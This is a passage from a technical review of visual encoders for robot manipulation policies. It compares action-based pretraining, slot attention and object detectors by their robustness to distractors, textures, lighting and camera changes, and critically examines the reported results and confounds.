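Sharma and colleagues attribute CAIP's gain to learning from actions, because CAIP started from a smaller version of SigLIP 2 than the one it beat. But CAIP also saw thousands of hours of video from a viewpoint much like the robot's head camera, and its 88 hours of robot recordings showed the same make of hand as the test robot's. Separating the effect of the actions from the effect of the video would require a copy of SigLIP 2 trained further on the same video with captions instead of hand movements.

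CAIP's lead nearly disappeared on a simulated arm with a simple gripper, where it succeeded in 28 of 36 trials, compared with 26 for SigLIP 2 and 25 for DINOv2. A version of CAIP trained on half the data succeeded in only 22. Action-based training did not reliably improve on SigLIP 2, the image-and-caption encoder, when the robot looked unlike a human hand.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran something close to the missing control in *Robots Pre-train Robots*. They trained a ResNet-50 on about 36,000 of the 76,000 recordings in DROID, a dataset of people remotely operating a robot arm in many places. Their method, MCR (Manipulation Centric Representation), uses the robot's recorded states and actions as well as the video. They also retrained R3M on DROID without the states and actions.

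With the encoders frozen, the average success rate over 20 simulated tasks was 57% for the original R3M, 68% for R3M retrained on DROID and 79% for MCR. A network trained from scratch with image augmentation averaged 67%. Pretraining on robot video alone barely beat training from scratch, and the robot states and actions used to train MCR seem to account for most of its lead. MCR also omits R3M's language term, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of states and actions.

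On a real arm, MCR succeeded in 23 of 30 trials across three tasks. The next best encoder, VC-1, succeeded in 13, and R3M in 11. The objects started in positions absent from the demonstrations, but Jiang and colleagues did not test new lighting, new textures or added distractors. Their results support the idea that action-based pretraining helps robots learn tasks from few demonstrations, but they do not show whether it makes policies robust.

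### What a moving arm can teach

MCR's loss has three terms. One trains the encoder to match an image to the robot's state at the same moment. Let z_t be the image feature at time t, and let d_t contain three consecutive robot states and the two actions between them. A small network H converts d_t to the same size as z_t, and S is the negative distance, as in R3M's loss. The term is

−log [ exp S(z_t, H(d_t)) / ( exp S(z_t, H(d_t)) + exp S(z_t, H(d_k)) ) ]

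where k is another time in the same recording. The wall looks the same at both times, so recording it doesn't help the encoder find the right match. In CAIP's training, by contrast, the wrong movements come from the whole batch, and an encoder that recognises a kitchen can rule out movements that rarely happen in kitchens.

Drawing both times from one recording also has a drawback. An untouched cup stays as still as the wall, so this term does not reward the encoder for representing the cup's position. But it does reward representing the arm's shadow, the same unreliable cue that Tsagkas and colleagues' policy attended to.

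The second term trains the encoder to predict the robot's action from z_t, using squared error. This does reward recording the cup, because the direction of the reach depends on it, but it also rewards recording any background that predicts the direction. The third term, R3M's comparison of frames by time, can reward recording backgrounds too. On three simulated tasks, success fell from 83.2% to 66.2% without the state-matching term, to 71.3% without action prediction, and to 72.0% without the time comparison.

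Jiang and colleagues also measured whether each encoder responded to the gripper and the task's objects. They compared masks of these with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each image region affects a network's output. The overlap correlated with success at r = 0.93. The study has only six pretrained encoders, but a correlation that high would still be significant at the 5% level. Like Tsagkas and colleagues' attention measure, the overlap measure counts only relevant objects. But the correlation is with success in familiar scenes, and heatmaps can't rule out a shortcut.

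### Random play

An encoder or policy can also learn from two frames at once. In inverse dynamics, a network sees the scene before and after a movement and predicts the action that caused the change. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do*, use this to pretrain a policy built on a vision-language model, with the loss

‖ f(φ(o_t), φ(o_{t+1})) − a_t ‖²

where φ is the visual encoder, f is the rest of the network and o_t and o_{t+1} are consecutive images. A second stage replaces the later image with a written instruction and trains the policy by behaviour cloning. They call the method TAP, for task-agnostic pretraining.

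In the real-robot test of TAP, a WidowX arm spent 30 hours making random movements on a table while a person periodically rearranged the objects. The second training stage used 200 demonstrations per task. The baselines were TAP's architecture trained only on the demonstrations, and NORA, a policy pretrained on about a million robot demonstrations and then fine-tuned. Each figure below comes from 20 trials.

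| Scene | Carrot on plate: demonstrations only | TAP | NORA | Push pumpkin: demonstrations only | TAP | NORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20% | 40% | 65% | 55% | 75% | 85% |
| New arm starting pose | 20% | 30% | 65% | 45% | 75% | 80% |
| Distractors | 5% | 30% | 40% | 5% | 65% | 60% |
| New tablecloth | 0% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 65% | 55% |
| Moved camera | 0% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

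With the camera moved, TAP succeeded in 8 of 40 trials across the two tasks and NORA in none, a difference unlikely to come from chance variation between trials (p ≈ 0.005, Fisher's exact test). The camera changes were "minor" according to the appendix, but TAP's success rate still fell by more than half. TAP's training also included 30 hours of practice on the same robot, while NORA's pretraining data came from other laboratories, so familiarity with the workspace could explain part of TAP's advantage.

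The experiment is weak evidence about encoders in particular. Shi and colleagues argue that inverse dynamics training forces the visual encoder to represent what changes between frames, but according to their appendix, the encoder was frozen during that stage and changed only during behaviour cloning. Whatever the policy learned from random play must have been stored in its later layers.

The TAP paper also claims that play makes static distractors "semantically invisible" to the policy. Yet about three quarters of TAP's failures on the real robot were well-executed movements towards the wrong goal, and the paper's example is a smooth grasp of a distractor.

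Random play can help avoid shortcuts because the program chose the arm's movements without using any information about the scene, so no tablecloth or lamp could predict them. But the movements were also unrelated to the cup's position, so play can teach the policy how its commands move the arm but not to reach for the cup. The policy has to learn that from the 200 demonstrations, and if the cup always stands on a blue cloth in them, the policy can still learn to rely on the cloth.

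### When the background predicts the action

People's actions depend on where they are. Hands at a sink often wash things, so the presence of a sink changes p(a | x), and CAIP's loss rewards the encoder for representing the sink. The same is true of any irrelevant feature that happens to accompany certain actions in the pretraining data.

CAIP's data may contain such a feature. The laboratory recordings run at 20 frames per second and the rest at 30. Unless Sharma and colleagues resampled them, 64 steps cover 3.2 seconds in the laboratory recordings and 2.1 seconds in the others, so a hand moving at the same speed travels further per step in the laboratory recordings. Most laboratory recordings also used motion-tracking gloves, which probably give less noisy movements than estimates from video. An encoder could rule out most of the wrong movements in a batch by recognising the laboratory's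 table.

A hypothetical calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that hands often hide the cup, so the encoder identifies its side correctly only 80% of the time, and that the cloth is on the cup's side in 90% of the pretraining recordings. Suppose also that left and right are equally common, and the encoder's mistakes are unrelated to the cloth. If the encoder's reading puts the cup on the left but the cloth is on the right, the probability that the hand will reach left is

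(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

The best prediction therefore follows the cloth. If the cloth's side were random in the pretraining data, the probability would be 0.80, and the cloth would not improve the prediction. Action-based pretraining can thus protect a policy from a shortcut in its demonstrations only if the pretraining data don't contain the same correlation. Video from thousands of homes probably doesn't link cups with blue cloths, but it probably does link mugs with kettles, because they stand near each other in most homes.

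None of the three studies tested for shortcut learning, because none paired a cue from the pretraining data or the demonstrations with the wrong action. Sharma and colleagues and Shi and colleagues tested new appearances or camera positions, and Jiang and colleagues tested new object positions. Sharma and colleagues also found that a linear classifier predicted which hand movement followed a held-out image more accurately from CAIP's features than from those of SigLIP, DINOv2, MVP or R3M. This shows that information about movement is easy to read from CAIP's features, but information about the room might be too.

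To test the hypothesis directly, experimenters could pretrain several copies of an encoder on recordings that differ only in how often the cloth marks the target, for example 50%, 90% and 100% of the time. They would freeze each copy, train a policy on demonstrations in which the cloth always marks the target, and then move the cloth. If the hypothesis is right, the policy using the 50% encoder should reach for the cup more often than one using an image-only encoder pretrained on the same recordings. With the 100% encoder, that advantage should shrink or reverse.

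## Slot-based encoders on simulated and real robot arms

A slot-based encoder groups the patch vectors of an image into about ten slots, ideally one per object, before the policy receives any input. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* describes a "structural bottleneck hypothesis", which says that an encoder that must represent a scene as separate objects is less sensitive to changes in appearance and makes the policy less reliant on spurious correlations. The robot experiments test sensitivity to appearance but not reliance on spurious correlations.

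### How slots compete for patches

The grouping module comes from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It takes N patch vectors and returns K slots:

1. Draw K starting slots at random from one Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread are trainable.
2. Turn each slot into a query, and each patch into a key and a value, using trainable linear layers. The score of patch i for slot j is M_ij = k_i · q_j / √D, where D is the length of a key.
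3. For each patch, apply a softmax across the slots. This gives shares that add up to 1: attn_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il).
4. For each slot, divide its shares by their total over all patches, and use the results as weights in a mean of the patch values.
5. Combine each slot with its mean, using a small recurrent network.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds.

The competition happens in step 3. In ordinary attention, including the AFA layer of Tsagkas and colleagues, the softmax runs across the patches, so two queries can both pick the cup. In slot attention, a patch can give more to one slot only by giving less to the others. Here is a hypothetical first round with two slots and three patches:

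| Patch | Score for slot 1 | Score for slot 2 | Share to slot 1 | Share to slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Cloth | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Wall | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Slot 1's shares add up to 1.27, so the cup provides 0.88/1.27, or 69%, of the slot's mean. The cloth provides 51% of slot 2's mean. In the next round, slot 1 will usually match the cup better, and the division between the slots becomes sharper.

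Slot attention divides each patch among the slots in shares that add up to 1, so it can't leave any patch out. It has to put a stuffed toy in some slot, whereas AFA can give the toy almost no weight.

All the slots start from the same distribution and pass through the same layers, so any slot can hold any object, and the number of slots, K, can change after training. Locatello and colleagues trained the module with seven slots on rendered scenes of up to six solid shapes. When they increased K to eleven after training, the module still separated the objects well in scenes of up to ten shapes.

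The model was trained to reconstruct images. A decoder turned each slot into its own picture and mask, and the loss was the squared pixel error of the combined picture. On the scenes with up to six shapes, the masks scored 98.8% for matching the true outlines, on a measure where random grouping scores 0. But Locatello and colleagues expected trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures, which are common in a robot's workspace.

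### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* that, on realistic rendered scenes, slot attention trained on pixels separated objects only about as well as cutting the image into a regular grid of blocks. Their explanation is that a model can quickly lower the pixel error by matching colours, without finding any objects.

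Their method, DINOSAUR, reconstructs the patch features h of a frozen DINO encoder instead. In the simpler of its two versions, a small network turns slot k into a prediction ŷ_k and a map α_k for all the patches. The loss is

‖ Σ_k m_k ⊙ ŷ_k − h ‖², with m_k = softmax_k(α_k)

where ⊙ means that each patch's prediction is multiplied by that patch's mask value. DINO's features are fairly uniform within an object, so one slot can reconstruct a whole object with little information.

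The reconstruction target matters more than the encoder for finding objects. A pretrained vision transformer produced striped masks when trained to reconstruct pixels, while a ResNet trained from scratch to reconstruct features found objects. Even masked autoencoder features worked nearly as well as DINO's as a target, although they made a poor input for policies in Burns and colleagues' tests.

The decoder also affects what counts as an object. A transformer decoder tends to put related objects in one slot, while the simpler decoder separates them better. A robot that has to choose between two cups needs them in separate slots.

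This approach works poorly with fine-tuning. When Seitzer and colleagues trained the vision transformer along with the slots, the slots stopped focusing on objects. In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) list the inability to fine-tune the encoder as one of two main limitations of slot attention methods. The other is a lack of high-level information, which they say makes the methods too sensitive to low-level features. That claim about sensitivity is nearly the opposite of the structural bottleneck hypothesis, although they studied finding objects in images, not robot control. Fine-tuning considerably raised the success of ordinary encoders in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so slot-based encoders may be missing a similar gain.

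*Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2023) extends DINOSAUR to video. Its method, VideoSAUR, adds a loss that trains the model to predict, for each patch in the current frame, which patches in a later frame will have similar features. Patches of the same object tend to move together, which gives the model another signal for grouping them into one slot.

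### Slots and the size of the cloth

Slots could weaken one cause of shortcut learning, the size of the spurious feature. Suppose the cup covers 4 patches and the blue cloth covers 36, and each patch indicates equally strongly which side its object is on. Averaging all the patches makes the cloth's signal nine times as strong as the cup's. By the earlier formula, a linear policy then gives the cloth 36²/(4² + 36²), or about 99%, of the weight. A slot is a weighted mean over its own patches, so its signal doesn't get stronger as the object gets larger. If the cup and the cloth fill one slot each, the cloth's weight falls to 50%.

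That reduces the problem but does not solve it. When the cup is on the left and the cloth is on the right, their contributions cancel, and the policy favors neither side. Favoring the cup's slot would not lower the loss on the demonstrations.

The calculation also assumes that the slots separate the two objects. Seitzer and colleagues describe slot attention as grouping visual patterns that repeat independently across a dataset. If the module learned only from the demonstrations, where the cup and the cloth never appear independently, one slot might hold both. Training the module on other images that show cups without the cloth avoids this problem.

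### Earlier control experiments

In *Visuomotor Control in Multi-Object Scenes Using Object-Aware Representations*, Heravi, Wahid and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional encoder with slot attention and pixel reconstruction, then froze it. A simulated arm had to push one of eight coloured blocks to a purple rod. The policy's input was the encoder's dense features, not the slots, so the experiment tested whether learning to form slots improves those features. The table shows success rates for different numbers of demonstrations.

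| Policy input | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 36.9% | 78.9% | 88.8% | 95.1% |
| Features trained without slots | 46.0% | 61.3% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| Features trained with slots | 57.1% | 86.0% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| Raw image and true object outlines | 78.5% | 93.5% | 94.8% | 95.4% |

Slots helped most when there were few demonstrations, and the gain over raw images disappeared at 10,000 demonstrations. The comparison with features trained without slots is useful because both encoders learned from the same pixel loss. All the tests used familiar-looking scenes, so they don't show whether slots made the policy more robust.

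Heravi and colleagues also trained a small network to predict block positions from the slot masks. With eight blocks in the scene, it located the red and blue blocks to within about 5 cm in 79% to 87% of cases, but the yellow and green ones in only 16% to 23%. The two yellow blocks had similar shapes, as did the two green ones, and the slots sometimes swapped them. Swapping blocks of the same colour barely changes the pixel error, so the loss does little to prevent this.

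Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the benefit of pretrained slots depends on the task. When an agent had to find the odd one out among simple shapes, most agents given pretrained slots did about as well as agents given the true state of every object, while agents given a grid of features failed. When the agent had to reach a fixed target without touching distractors, most types of encoder succeeded more than 80% of the time.

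Changing the distractors' colours in that reaching task did little harm with any encoder. These agents had trained with distractors in random positions and earned no reward if they touched one first. Demonstrations filmed in a tidy scene don't teach a robot to avoid distractors.

How the agent processed the slots also mattered. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the transformer that combined the slots with a plain network, success with their best slot encoder fell from 97.9% to 23.8% on one of the odd-one-out tasks.

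### Slots in Meta-World and LIBERO

Chapin, Machado and colleagues ran larger tests on robot arms in *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) and *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026). Their version of DINOSAUR groups the features of a frozen DINOv2 encoder into ten slots. They trained one copy of the slot module on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and another on a mixture of three robot datasets with over 188,000 recordings. They also trained two copies of VideoSAUR, one on YouTube videos and one on the robot mixture.

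In simulation, they trained a transformer policy on ten Meta-World tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task and every encoder frozen. They then tested it under appearance shifts by adding distractors, changing the table's texture or changing the lighting. Each score for one kind of change covers three training runs, with 50 trials per task in each run.

The table combines both reports. Theia is an encoder trained to reproduce the features of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels.

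| Encoder | Familiar scenes | Distractors | New textures | New lighting | Average of the three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, patch vectors | over 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Theia | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| DINOSAUR, COCO | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DINOSAUR, robot data | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| VideoSAUR, YouTube | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
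| VideoSAUR, robot data | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Theia, which has no slots, matched the slot-based encoders on average. Every slot-based encoder did better than Theia with new textures and new lighting, while Theia did best with distractors. Chapin and colleagues suggest that learning from CLIP, which matches images with text, helps the policy ignore irrelevant patches. They did not test this, for example by training Theia without CLIP.

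Comparing DINOSAUR trained on COCO with DINOv2 is more informative, because both use the same frozen DINOv2 features. Slots raised success by 21 percentage points with new textures and 19 with new lighting, but lowered it by 18 with distractors. Using the robot data recovered most of the loss with distractors, but success with new textures and lighting fell somewhat.

The other encoders did far worse under these changes. ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet matched the best slot-based encoders in familiar scenes, at 0.76, but fell to about 0.1. R3M fell from 0.68 to zero in every changed condition, even though it had pressed the button in every trial in familiar scenes.

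R3M's zero with distractors is surprising because R3M had performed well with new distractors in Xie and colleagues' Factor World, the source of the changes Chapin and colleagues tested. Xie and colleagues used at least 1,000 demonstrations per task from several environments, which may explain the difference. Or Chapin and colleagues may have made a mistake in how they used R3M.

They also trained policies on LIBERO-90, 90 simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. VideoSAUR trained on robot data succeeded in 86% of trials, 9 points above Theia, and DINOSAUR trained on robot data succeeded in 77%. LIBERO-90 does not test policies in changed scenes, so these results show only that ten slots contain enough information for scenes with many objects.

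### A baseline that doubled

DINOv2's average under the three changes rose from 0.18 in Chapin and colleagues' 2025 report to 0.39 in their 2026 report. The scores of the other encoders that appear in both tables stayed the same, so the increase probably comes from how the policy used DINOv2's output.

The appendix of the 2025 report states that the DINOv2 policy used the global vector because it always did better than the patch vectors. The 2026 report contradicts this, stating that the policies used patch vectors wherever an encoder produced both, because patch vectors consistently did better. Neither report explains why the scores changed. The most likely reason is the switch from one vector to 196, but a correction to the code or a new training run could also have contributed.

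| DINOv2 in Meta-World | Distractors | New textures | New lighting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, global vector | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 2026, patch vectors | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

DINOSAUR trained on COCO led DINOv2 by 28 percentage points in 2025 but by only 7 in 2026. If the switch explains this drop, three quarters of the apparent benefit of slots would have come from comparing them with a single global vector. Giving the policy several local vectors and letting its transformer select among them would account for most of the gain. This fits Tsagkas and colleagues' argument that the global vector makes frozen encoders fragile.

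The two reports also describe the COCO-trained encoder differently. In the 2026 version, it includes a transformer layer that passes slots from one frame to the next, which the 2025 report describes only for VideoSAUR. The Meta-World scores are identical in both, so it is unclear whether the encoder passed slots between frames in these tests.

### Two real arms

In 2025, Chapin and colleagues used an SO-100, a robot arm that costs about $300. They tested it on five tasks, including closing a drawer, folding a bag and putting a banana in a bowl. They collected 30 demonstrations for each task and ran each task ten times per condition, so each result below comes from 50 trials. They used only DINOv2's global vector in these experiments.

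| Encoder | Familiar scenes | Distractors | New textures | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| DINOv2, global vector | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Theia | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| DINOSAUR, COCO | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| DINOSAUR, robot data | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| VideoSAUR, YouTube | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| VideoSAUR, robot data | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

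VideoSAUR trained on robot data had the highest success with new textures and lighting, but it already had much of that lead in familiar scenes. Its success fell by 22 percentage points with new textures and 14 with new lighting, compared with 10 and 8 for DINOSAUR trained on the same data and 4 and 10 for Theia. These figures, from Chapin and colleagues, contradict their statement that VideoSAUR had the smallest drops under these two changes. With distractors, VideoSAUR trained on robot data lost 48 points and Theia lost none.

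The lead in familiar scenes also comes almost entirely from one task. VideoSAUR trained on robot data succeeded in 36 of 50 trials and ResNet-50 in 25. Ten of the eleven extra successes came from opening a drawer, where ResNet-50 failed every trial. The two encoders had identical scores on closing the drawer, putting a coffee capsule away and moving the banana.

The 2026 experiment used a Franka arm and four tasks: stacking bowls in a pan, putting a screwdriver in a drawer, putting cans in a bin and placing plates in a rack. Each task had 50 demonstrations, and each condition had 12 trials per task. The changed scenes had distractors or new textures but not new lighting.

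| Encoder | Distractors | New textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VC-1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| DINOv2, patch vectors | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Theia | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| DINOSAUR, COCO | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| DINOSAUR, robot data | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The best evidence that slots make a policy more robust comes from DINOSAUR trained on COCO, which succeeded in about 27 of 96 trials under changed conditions, compared with 7 for the DINOv2 patch vectors it was built on. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a difference (p < 0.001, Fisher's exact test). ResNet-50 succeeded in 12 trials, and chance is also unlikely to produce that gap (p ≈ 0.01).

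In familiar scenes, ResNet-50 did about as well as DINOSAUR trained on robot data (0.56) and better than DINOSAUR trained on COCO (0.48). When the scene changed, ResNet-50 kept only about a fifth of its success, while the two slot-based DINOSAUR encoders kept 73% and 58%. A head start in familiar scenes therefore cannot explain their advantage over ResNet-50.

The p-values are calculated as if the trials were independent, but each policy uses the same trained network for its trials on all four tasks. Another training run could give a different result. The advantage of robot data over COCO, 39 successes against 27, could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1).

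Theia had the best distractor score in Meta-World and on the SO-100, but on the Franka it succeeded in only about 3 of 48 trials with distractors. The arm, tasks and policy all differed between the two real-robot experiments, so the results can't show which difference mattered.

### What the slot module was trained on

On the real arms, robot data helped the slot-based encoders in familiar scenes only when it came from several sources. Chapin and colleagues trained the slot module on each robot dataset separately and compared the success rates:

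| Training data for the slots | VideoSAUR on the SO-100 | DINOSAUR on the Franka |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube videos or COCO photographs | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| BridgeData V2 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Fractal | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| DROID | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| All three robot datasets | 0.70 | 0.56 |

(In the main results, the first and last VideoSAUR scores are 0.60 and 0.72.) On both arms, each robot dataset alone did worse than ordinary photographs or videos, and the mixture did better. These results are consistent with Dasari and colleagues' earlier finding that the variety of the pretraining images mattered more than their similarity to the robot's task.

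In simulation, VideoSAUR often did better when trained on a single robot dataset than on YouTube videos. The YouTube version scored 0.63 in Meta-World, below all three versions trained on a single robot dataset. In LIBERO-90 it scored 0.77, below the BridgeData V2 (0.84) and DROID (0.78) versions but above the Fractal version (0.60). The DROID version had the highest of the five Meta-World scores (0.79) but the lowest score on the real SO-100 arm, which is another reason not to rely on a simulator alone when choosing an encoder.

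### Objects or compression

The comparison between DINOSAUR and DINOv2 doesn't isolate the effect of grouping patches into objects, because DINOSAUR also gives the policy a much smaller input. Its ten 128-number slots total 1,280 numbers per image, compared with about 150,000 for DINOv2's 196 patch vectors. With 50 demonstrations per task, a policy has many more ways to overfit to the larger input.

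A control could reduce the same patch vectors to ten vectors of the same length without forming objects, such as by averaging them over ten fixed regions and compressing the results. If a policy trained on these vectors were as robust as the slot-based one, the benefit would come from compression. The nearest existing control is the set of features that Heravi and colleagues trained without slots, but their policies used dense features and were not tested in changed scenes.

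The version of DINOSAUR trained on the robot mixture also learned from recordings that were not in DINOv2's training data. A fair comparison would train another small module on the same recordings, with the same feature reconstruction loss but no competition between slots.

### When a distractor joins the cup

In a 2025 report, Chapin and colleagues examined the slot masks to find out why DINOSAUR did poorly with distractors in Meta-World. The slots for the background and the robot arm hardly changed, but parts of the distractors appeared in the slots for the target object or the gripper, which they call slot merging. In one example, the slot that should have held only the hammer also held a brown box.

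Slots merge objects because the softmax divides each patch among the slots, so a new object has to share a slot if all of them are occupied. Suppose a slot holds a cup that covers 4 patches, and a box that covers 12 patches joins it with the same share per patch. The cup's contribution to the slot falls from 100% to 25%, so the policy receives a vector that describes mostly the box. A policy that received patch vectors would still have the cup's 4 vectors. This may be why DINOv2 patches did better than slots in Meta-World when distractors were present.

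The masks show that slot merging occurs, but not how many failures it causes. To test this, Chapin and colleagues changed the number of slots in the encoder trained on robot data, but not its weights. They trained a separate policy for each slot count (4, 7, 10, 14, 16 and 20).

| Number of slots | Familiar scenes | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | not stated | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 20 | about 0.61 | 0.60 |

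With 20 slots, distractors barely hurt performance, as expected if slot merging caused most of the failures. The improvement from 10 slots to 20 could be due to chance, because the reported spread for the ten-slot distractor score (±0.14) is as large as the gain. But scores stayed around 0.60 at the higher slot counts, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

But extra slots lower success in familiar scenes. Chapin and colleagues suggest that when few objects are in view, the extra slots split useful objects into parts, and the policy then picks out the relevant slots less reliably. Heravi and colleagues' policies, also tested in familiar scenes, improved up to 16 slots and did much worse with 20. However, they varied the number of slots during the encoder's training, and their policy read dense features.

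Based on these figures, 20 slots would give a higher overall success rate than 10 only if more than about half of all trials had distractors. Even then, Theia would do better in Meta-World, where its success rate was 0.65 with distractors and 0.75 in familiar scenes. Chapin and colleagues did not report results for other slot numbers under new textures or lighting, where slots had their clearest advantage.

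A better solution might adjust the number of slots to each scene. *QASA* (2026) proposes a form of slot attention that does this, but for finding objects in images rather than controlling a robot. A robot policy would still have to handle a varying number of slots, including slots for distractors absent from its demonstrations.

The number of slots could also affect shortcut learning. With too few, the cup and the cloth might share a slot, and the policy would not receive them as separate objects. Even if each object had its own slot, the cloth would still predict the right action in every demonstration. Repeating the slot-count experiment with the cloth moved away from the cup would test whether separate slots make the policy more likely to follow the cup.

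## Objects found by detectors and segmentation models

Slot attention assigns every part of an image to a slot, so the background always reaches the policy. A pretrained detector, which draws boxes around likely objects, or a segmentation model, which outlines them pixel by pixel, lets a designer leave out most of the image. In the cup-and-cloth example, giving the policy only the cup sets the cloth's strength b to zero, which removes the shortcut. But this requires choosing the cup as the object to keep. That choice can be based on the demonstrations or made by a person or another model, and it can be wrong in each case.

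### Pouring into the brown mug

Devin, Abbeel and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Object-Centric Representations for Generalizable Robot Learning*, let the demonstrations decide. Their method has five steps:

1. A detector trained on COCO photographs proposes boxes o_i that may contain objects.
2. An image classifier trained on ImageNet turns the contents of each box into a vector f(o_i), scaled to length 1.
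3. A trainable vector w gives each box the weight p_i = exp(w · f(o_i)) / Σ_k exp(w · f(o_k)).
4. A small network reads the weighted average of the box coordinates, together with the robot's joint and gripper state, and predicts the next movement in the demonstrations. The prediction error trains w, and a penalty pushes the weight towards a single box.
5. With w fixed, a policy learns the task by reinforcement learning. Its only visual input is the coordinates of the box with the highest weight.

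The appearance features are used to select the box but are not passed to the policy. The colour of the table or the mug can therefore affect the robot's movements only by changing which box is selected.

A PR2 robot learned to pour almonds into a brown mug on a plain table. It then poured into mugs of several other colours and into the brown mug in a cluttered scene. A policy trained from raw pixels could pour into the training mug and another brown one but ignored mugs of other colours.

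The original demonstrations showed one mug, so they were consistent with both "pour into the brown mug" and "pour into any mug". When a pink mug stood beside the brown one, the attention selected the pink mug, and the robot succeeded in only 50% of trials. Devin and colleagues then added six demonstrations of pouring into the brown mug with the pink one in view. The pink mug's position did not predict the arm's movement, so training pushed w towards features specific to the brown mug. After training on these demonstrations, the robot chose correctly every time, whether the other mug was pink or black and white. These trials come close to a correlation-breaking test, because a feature that had always marked the target was now also present on another object.

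Demonstrations can also widen the range of objects a robot attends to. In a second task, the robot swept an orange into a dustpan, and its attention at first responded only to oranges. After a few demonstrations with lemons and limes, it responded to those fruits too. The robot then ignored an apple, an apricot and a purple cup, but orange and green cups confused it. Devin and colleagues suggest that the cups' round bases looked like fruit. Colour probably contributed, since the robot ignored the purple cup.

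A demonstrator can correct only the confusions that the demonstrations expose. If the brown mug had always stood on a blue cloth, a box around the cloth would have predicted the movements about as well as a box around the mug. The method partly addresses this by initializing w from one cropped picture of the target, which provides information about which object matters that the demonstrations lack.

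### A scribble on one frame

*Learning Generalizable Manipulation Policies with Object-Centric 3D Representations* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes GROOT, a system in which the demonstrator identifies the task's objects by scribbling on them in a single frame. One pretrained model turns the scribbles into outlines, and another tracks those outlines through the remaining recordings and during deployment.

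A depth camera measures the distance to each outlined pixel, which lets GROOT convert the outlines into points in space. In standard notation, a pixel at (u, v) with depth d becomes

p = R · d · K⁻¹ (u, v, 1)ᵀ + t

where K describes the camera's optics, and R and t give its orientation and position relative to the robot's base. If someone moves the camera and updates R and t, a given spot on the mug keeps the same coordinates. The policy reads these points without their colours. During training, GROOT also hides 60% of the point clusters in simulation and 75% on the real robot, so that the policy learns to cope with partly visible objects.

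Zhu and colleagues compared four policies on three simulated LIBERO tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. BC-RNN takes whole images as input. VIOLA uses objects proposed by a general detector, without selecting the relevant ones. MAE-Policy uses image patches and hides a random share of them during training. These three baselines also received depth. Each figure in the table is the average success rate over the three tasks and covers 180 trials.

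| Scene | BC-RNN | VIOLA | MAE-Policy | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 57% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| New background, easy | 25% | 74% | 56% | 69% |
| New background, hard | 0% | 18% | 30% | 68% |
| Moved camera, easy | 0% | 2% | 59% | 72% |
| Moved camera, hard | 0% | 2% | 33% | 58% |

VIOLA did slightly better than GROOT in familiar scenes and with the easy background. With the hard background, which combined new lighting with a tablecloth printed with objects, VIOLA lost 61 percentage points and GROOT lost 5, so finding objects was not enough for robustness here. VIOLA's general detector may well have picked out the printed objects, whereas GROOT tracked only what the demonstrator had marked.

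Unlike the baselines, GROOT also drops colour and uses three-dimensional coordinates. In an ablation on one task, a version that used full colour-and-depth images failed in all four changed scenes. Switching to point clouds of the robot and the marked objects helped with new backgrounds. Removing the robot's own points then helped with small camera changes, and hiding random clusters of points helped with large ones. But the switch to point clouds removed the background and the colour together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

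On a real arm, GROOT learned five tasks, such as putting a mug on a coaster and stamping a sheet of paper. The background tests used 30 trials per task and covered different table colours, lighting and distractors. Zhu and colleagues report high success rates with new backgrounds, camera angles and objects, and say that most failures were grasps that missed by a few millimetres. They report no other method's results on the real arm, so those trials cannot show how much selecting objects helped.

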